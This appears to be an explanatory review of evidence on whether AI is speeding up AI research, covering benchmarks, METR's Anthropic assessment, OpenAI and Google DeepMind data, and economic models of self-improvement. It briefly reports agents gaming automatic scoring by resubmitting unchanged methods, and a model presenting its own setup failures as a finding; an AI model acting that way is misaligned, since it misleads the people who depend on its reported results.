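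The agents did about as well in thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea as in thirty where they chose their own direction. For problems with a quick, automatic score, being able to try many things seems to have mattered more than the starting point.

The experiment closest to AI building its successor used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the behaviour of an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, which covers only ten chosen problems, so it didn't reproduce Anthropic's alignment training as a whole.

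Automatic scoring also encourages cheating. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

### Designing experiments

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming, using eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the result. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

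Claude Opus 5.5 beat that standard. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the model to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, the model would match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours.

Whether the data show acceleration depends on the measure. The compute saved by the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, but their final score relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

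Part of this disagreement may come from the units. Suppose a score rises by one point each time the experimenter doubles the hours of compute. Then 2 hours earn 1 point, 4 hours earn 2, 16 hours earn 4 and 256 hours earn 8. If a model's score doubles steadily from 1 to 8, the equivalent hours first double, then multiply by 4, then by 16. This would produce a gradual bend, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a sudden one. Ten months of data after the break is not much to distinguish the two.

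### Where judgement decides

All the experiments so far gave the AI a problem and a way to score its work. Models do much worse when they have to choose the problem themselves, or when only an experienced person can tell whether the work is good.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's lead over guessing was a little over a third of a researcher's. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model could be no better than guessing.

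The human figure is somewhat inflated because Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. No one carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar weakness. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas, but the benchmark would count a good idea that nobody else had as a miss.

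In a test in political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared recent models with a prominent political scientist's published work. The models were better at designing studies but seldom chose better questions.

Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. GPT-6 Astra made an objective error in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

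*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested six models. None met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

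The "none on any task" result excludes a simple charting task that Epoch AI had removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the score on the remaining tasks could stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work.

Weak judgement could also make research look faster than it is. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research done by AI on questions that are hard to check may be convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A trial that counts finished work would record such research as a gain.

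### Two large rewrites

The most impressive speed-ups come from individual projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) reports that Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000. That engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, which would make the project roughly three to seven times faster in calendar time.

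These cases show that such projects are now possible, which an average from a trial could not show, but they are poor evidence of a typical speed-up. No second team did the same job without AI, so the comparison relies on the engineer's guess at how long that would have taken. People are also more likely to write about rewrites that worked than about ones they abandoned. And rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

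The time saved can also overstate the benefit. If GitHub would never have spent two years of a team's time on a rewrite, AI made the project worthwhile but didn't save two years of work.

### How a large gain shrinks in the whole

A tenfold gain on some tasks makes a much smaller difference to a whole job. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

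The parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If half of a 100-hour job becomes ten times faster, that half takes 5 hours and the other half still takes 50. The whole job then takes 55 hours instead of 100, which is about 1.8 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
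|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35% of software development. Doubling coding speed would therefore make the whole process only 14 to 21% faster, and even instant coding would make it at most 54% faster. Cotra thinks researchers would have to become ten times faster to double the pace of AI progress. For that, AI would have to take over at least 90% of their work, even if it did that part instantly. The remaining 10% could include little of the judgement that models still lack.

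The formula uses shares of working time from *before* people had AI. If half of that time went to tasks that AI makes ten times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.8 times. Someone who says "half my work is ten times faster" may instead mean half of their hours today. Without AI, 100 hours of their current work would take 50 + 500 = 550 hours, so they could honestly report being 5.5 times faster. That figure overstates their gain because they would have skipped many of those tasks without AI.

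### The missing data

Choosing between such figures requires records of how researchers spend their time, and outsiders don't have them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would fill this and other gaps. Existing data come mainly from benchmarks, most of them in software engineering. There is much less data on choosing and ranking research ideas, and little on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

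Chan and colleagues suggest software that automatically logs how researchers divide their day. They also want more trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. Companies could more easily report how many researchers they employ and how they divide spending between computing and staff. Companies worried about revealing secrets could report confidentially to a government, which might then publish only industry totals.

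Another proposed measure is the yearly gain in compute efficiency, which would help show whether faster work leads to faster progress. To rule out other causes, the company would also have to disclose changes in its staff and in the compute it uses for experiments.

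## Evidence from inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the leading companies, where staff use new models before the public does. In the autumn of 2026, three of these companies released some of their internal records or let outsiders study them. Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI's base models have suddenly started improving much faster at predicting text, while Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up.

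### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models themselves and hadn't asked to, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

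METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

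The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis matter more. An index like AECI depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across its test tasks. A model that starts solving the hardest tasks is judged to have improved more if those tasks are assumed to be much harder than the rest. Changing this assumption moves METR's estimate anywhere between 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, and 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

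The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's unusual access to internal models was most useful for distinguishing a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, and one exceptional model adds another 10 points. The index gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, and then returns to gaining 15. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's Mythos models produced such a jump in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the newer internal models rule out this explanation, and that they raised the estimated speed-up from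 about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each internal model to when most employees could use it.

There may still have been a jump as well as a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope after it was 1.63 times the slope before. The ratio was 1.69 when the reader allowed ten weeks after the first Mythos model for researchers to benefit from it. With so few models, the version with a jump is hard to distinguish from METR's, but both have a steeper slope at the end.

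### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, which was already growing beforehand and kept growing. Hiring is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counts two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment as mentioning it. Another researcher also favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

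METR thinks non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This is possible, but it complicates the case for AI, because a single bend in the chart then needs one explanation for its beginning and another for its continuation.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger started in 2024 and returned to after METR published, gives a simpler account. Growth in the public ECI sped up in 2024, from 6 points a year for models without reasoning training to 14 after reasoning models arrived, by Epoch AI's estimate. According to nostalgebraist, that speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024 and then one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company sped up once, roughly doubling its pace, and the frontier never sped up a second time. Anthropic's speed-up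 may have been the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

This explanation fits the 1.4 for all developers fairly well, since a gain that OpenAI already had in 2024 would raise the industry's pace much less when Anthropic caught up. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude it, because Anthropic could have shifted compute towards reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. The timing is a problem, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend. For the explanation to hold, the company would need to have scaled up that kind of training long after starting it.

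The forecaster Davidson (2026) takes a middle position in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than from more research effort.

The direct evidence for AI's contribution comes from the people doing the research. One told METR that some experiments hadn't seemed worth the day or two of programming each idea took, and that people test many more ideas now that AI helps. In informal polls on the company's Slack, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer in October was that the best internal model made people about 12 times faster at their own work. That is close to the tenfold gain Cotra thinks would be needed to double the pace of progress. But METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the developers in its first trial believed they had sped up when they had slowed down.

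Code output rose too. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, started rising in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. AI was therefore writing a lot of code when the models' progress sped up, though this can't show that one caused the other.

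AI was still mainly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

### Redactions and the August risk report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

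The hidden evidence does not all point towards a larger effect from AI. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and the redacted explanation from the interviews pointed away from AI. But outsiders would need the missing estimates of algorithmic progress to judge the 80% figure, and for now they have to take it on trust.

There are some grounds for that trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic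 had agreed to a check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, but dropped it partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR also faults its own baseline, because Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between March 2024 and October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. The benchmarks behind AECI are also becoming saturated, so the newest models' scores depend on fewer and fewer tasks that still distinguish strong models.

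Before METR finished, Anthropic had described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", in the public version of its August risk report. According to Brinsa, METR read a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

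Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

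Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, reads it as showing that Anthropic has passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic wrote more cautiously in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace in that earlier period than METR's slow baseline, the true ratio is lower than METR's.

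### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns an earlier stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed, so a probability of 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. The model's loss is the average over every word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Perplexity, the measure in the Penn Treebank record, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

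In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%.

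Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to compute, predict the opposite. In their usual form,

loss = floor + *A* × compute^(−*b*)

The floor is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Suppose the loss starts 1.00 above the floor and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The gap then shrinks to 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, so the improvements are 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13. If compute grows at a constant percentage rate, the loss falls by slightly less each year.

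The same formula casts doubt on the factor of seven. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would have to grow at least seven times as fast. If effective compute for pretraining had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000, each year. No estimate of hardware or algorithmic progress comes close. It is much more likely that OpenAI's base models had been improving abnormally slowly before 2026.

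*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, but steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3.

A post in *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an explanation for the bend in the chart that doesn't require AI to have played any part. OpenAI was widely known to have failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. The bend comes at almost the same time as Spud, a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used computing power it already had to train a quick series of larger models. The post doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to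 beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

A backlog of unused research predicts both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall, whereas help from AI predicts only the fall.

Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. Models read text in tokens, and OpenAI switched to a system with longer tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A longer token is harder to predict, so average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, which would hide some of the early progress. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

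The sample is all code, so a company could lower this loss by training on more or better code. Better data has produced large gains in the past. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

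Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of what makes recent models capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. OpenAI therefore progressed quickly during the years when its loss hardly changed, and the sevenfold figure describes one ingredient of progress. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan made the same point about reinforcement learning but called loss an excellent research tool.

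### OpenAI's agents on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also reports how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Estimated human time | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
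| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to these rates, with each of the two bands placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months, between METR's old trend of seven months and its newer one of 3.6. Two dates give only one growth rate, so they can't show whether growth sped up. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since people hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

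Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If research needs both kinds of work, the kind agents do less well limits the total gain.

Researchers clearly find the agents useful, because they spend a lot on them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single researcher. But spending and activity are inputs to research and don't measure how much progress it makes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

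### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* describes an internal capability index that had risen steadily. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

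About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, but that involvement could be one sentence of instructions or a day of work, so this figure is less informative than the index. The index stayed steady, which is evidence against assuming that AI speeds up progress just because it writes the code.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded different in an interview published a month later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed since the October figures, or he may have meant something broader than faster progress, since AI can contribute a lot to each model without making the models improve faster than before.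 The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, unlike his remark.

| Company | Measure | Period | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AECI, including internal models | Since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | Rising 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from internal data that readers mostly can't see |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss on its own code | Since February 2026, against 2022 to early 2026 | Falling 7.1 times as fast | OpenAI measured the loss; METR calculated the rates |
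| OpenAI | Research tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finish alone | March to October 2026 | Up from 23% to 46% | OpenAI's own estimate |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Up to October 2026 | Steady rate | Google DeepMind's own finding |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that need a person | October 2026 | About 88% | Google DeepMind's own finding |

Each company in the table used a different measure, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But if heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace, Google DeepMind should have noticed some speed-up by October. Either Anthropic gets much more out of its models, or part of its speed-up has a cause that Google DeepMind doesn't share.

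### Much shorter horizons in company data

Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In his comparison, the 80% horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. By this method, the best model of 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' own figures are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

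One of the three objections Naam records is that the ECI may not be the right starting point, but METR's direct measurements lead to a similar gap. The best public model it measured had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November, and 80% horizons are about a fifth as long, so roughly 5 hours. That is about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam has little Anthropic data to test this with and blames the company for not publishing more. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work gives the objection some support, because Claude did much better in it than an OpenAI model with about the same ECI.

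The objection about impossible tasks is probably the most important. Some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing permission or a request that makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, it can't reach 80%. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, so the same agent's 80% horizon will be far shorter on real work than on a benchmark.

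Different baselines for human completion time may account for much of the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to the code, and they may need 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task it rates at two hours could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale.

A constant gap, however large, would leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's more relevant claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Rough curves fitted to OpenAI's two bands support this claim at the 80% level. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon grows by a factor of more than two and a half. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curves well below the shortest band, but they suggest that OpenAI's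 agents have progressed to longer tasks much faster than they have become reliable on short ones.

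## Models of progress when AI helps to build AI

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled could reflect a one-time step up, a temporary burst, or a self-reinforcing rise. Economists' models of research show what each would require.

### The research model

These models treat research as a kind of production, in which people and equipment produce better methods. Each improvement usually costs more than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. A version for AI, adapted from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is

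growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *A* is software efficiency (how much a given amount of computing power can achieve), *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and *β* is larger the faster improvements get harder to find. Research effort combines two inputs:

*R* = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*)

*L* is the combined labour of people and AI, *E* is the compute available for experiments, and *a* is labour's weight, between 0 and 1. If the two inputs matter equally, *a* is one half, and quadrupling labour doubles research effort.

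When *A* doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^(*β*/*λ*) times as much effort. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort. The growth rate of efficiency then rises if *r* is above 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if *r* is 1, and falls if *r* is below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

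In one example, a single AI researcher produces one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so a second AI researcher can run on the same chips. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling of efficiency takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed triple each time | Papers needed double | Papers needed rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
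| 1 | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 4 | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.8 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three scenarios, including the last one, where efficiency would double infinitely many times before the end of month 8. Progress can also be fast for a while even as it slows. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year.

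### Is *r* above 1?

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Their best guess for *r* in AI software is 1 to 4. This range allows for improvements made after training and for entirely new abilities, which most of these estimates miss. They think each could double *r*, but these adjustments are little more than guesses. The image-recognition estimate, the most relevant one, has a range that extends below 1.

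That figure also measures research input only by the number of researchers, although their computing power was growing too. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles and experiment compute quadruples. Counting only researchers gives an *r* of ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.6. If researchers and compute count equally, research input grows by a factor of √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8, and *r* is only about 1.1.

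Cunningham and colleagues count both. They assume that efficiency, researchers and experiment compute have each tripled every year, which puts *r* at exactly 1, on the border. This result is very uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth vary so much. With the same growth in researchers and compute, a 2026 estimate of tenfold efficiency growth a year would give an *r* of 2.1, while the 1.5-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scales would give 0.4.

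Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't settle the question either. A 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that steady progress took ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But Davidson has estimated an *r* of about 5 for AI chips, meaning each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about five times. Chip research got harder, but not nearly fast enough to push *r* below 1.

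The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since applied a similar model to AI. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they found progress has sped up but each unit of it requires more resources than before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but only an *r* below 1 would rule it out.

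### How strong the loop is today

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the loop is weaker than *r* alone implies. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links: better methods raise a model's ECI score, a higher score raises research effort, and more effort improves methods. They estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, or about 15% more effort per point.

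To estimate the actual return, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift with the earlier model and a fourfold uplift with the later one, a figure that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. This implies that effort rises by 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. A doubling of efficiency then raises effort by only about 48%, or 0.56 of a doubling.

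Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and that speeding up people's tasks raises total research effort by less than the speedup. But they expect the return per point to grow as models improve. In a note on the paper (METR, 2026), METR researchers who worked on it write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

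The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October would just reach the threshold if it came from the same 16 points and labour were the only input to research. Neither condition is likely to hold. The internal models they were using probably score higher than Opus 4.8. If labour counts for half, a twelvefold uplift multiplies total effort by only about 3.5.

Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Combined with Cunningham and colleagues' other figures, this would mean AI had raised research effort by only 28 to 64% over those 16 points. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and adds that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

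According to Smith's summary, Naam also argues that AI can so far automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam saw no sign of acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic and OpenAI's loss figures appeared.

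Those later findings don't refute his main point, because a loop with little more than half the strength it needs to sustain itself can still double the pace. If each doubling of efficiency leads to 0.56 of another, one doubling from hiring or new chips eventually becomes 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 doublings. Methods would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, and would keep that pace as long as staff and compute kept growing at their old rates. Growth in training compute would push the figure higher, because it also makes AI a better researcher.

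### Cotra's calculation

Cotra works in the other direction. She starts from METR's estimate and asks how much AI must be speeding up researchers.

Cotra first separates methods from training compute, which is growing no faster than before. If both had contributed equally to growth in effective compute, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed twice as much as compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

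The formula above implies that making methods improve *m* times as fast takes *m*^(1/*a*) times as much labour if experiment compute stays on its old path. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally (*a* ≈ 1/2), so she squares *m* and gets 4 to 9 times as much labour. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

| Labour's weight | Methods improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
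|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16 | 39 | 81 |
| One third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| One half | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| All | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Last, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Because the human workforce grows at about its old rate, AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be perhaps tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible. She compares this to a time warp in which researchers think, read, type and do everything else ten times faster, which is much more useful than giving each of them a team of ten.

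In the research model, the required uplift grows quickly. The next table assumes that better methods previously tripled efficiency every year, that methods now improve 2.5 times as fast, that labour's weight is one half, and that *λ* is 1.

| *r* | Uplift needed at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 14 | 32 | 169 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 14 | 32 |
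| 4 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 14 |

Cotra's figure of 10 fits if AI has been driving the faster pace for only a few months, or if *r* is well above 1. If *r* is 1 and AI has been driving that pace for a full year, the uplift would have to be 169, which nobody at Anthropic reports.

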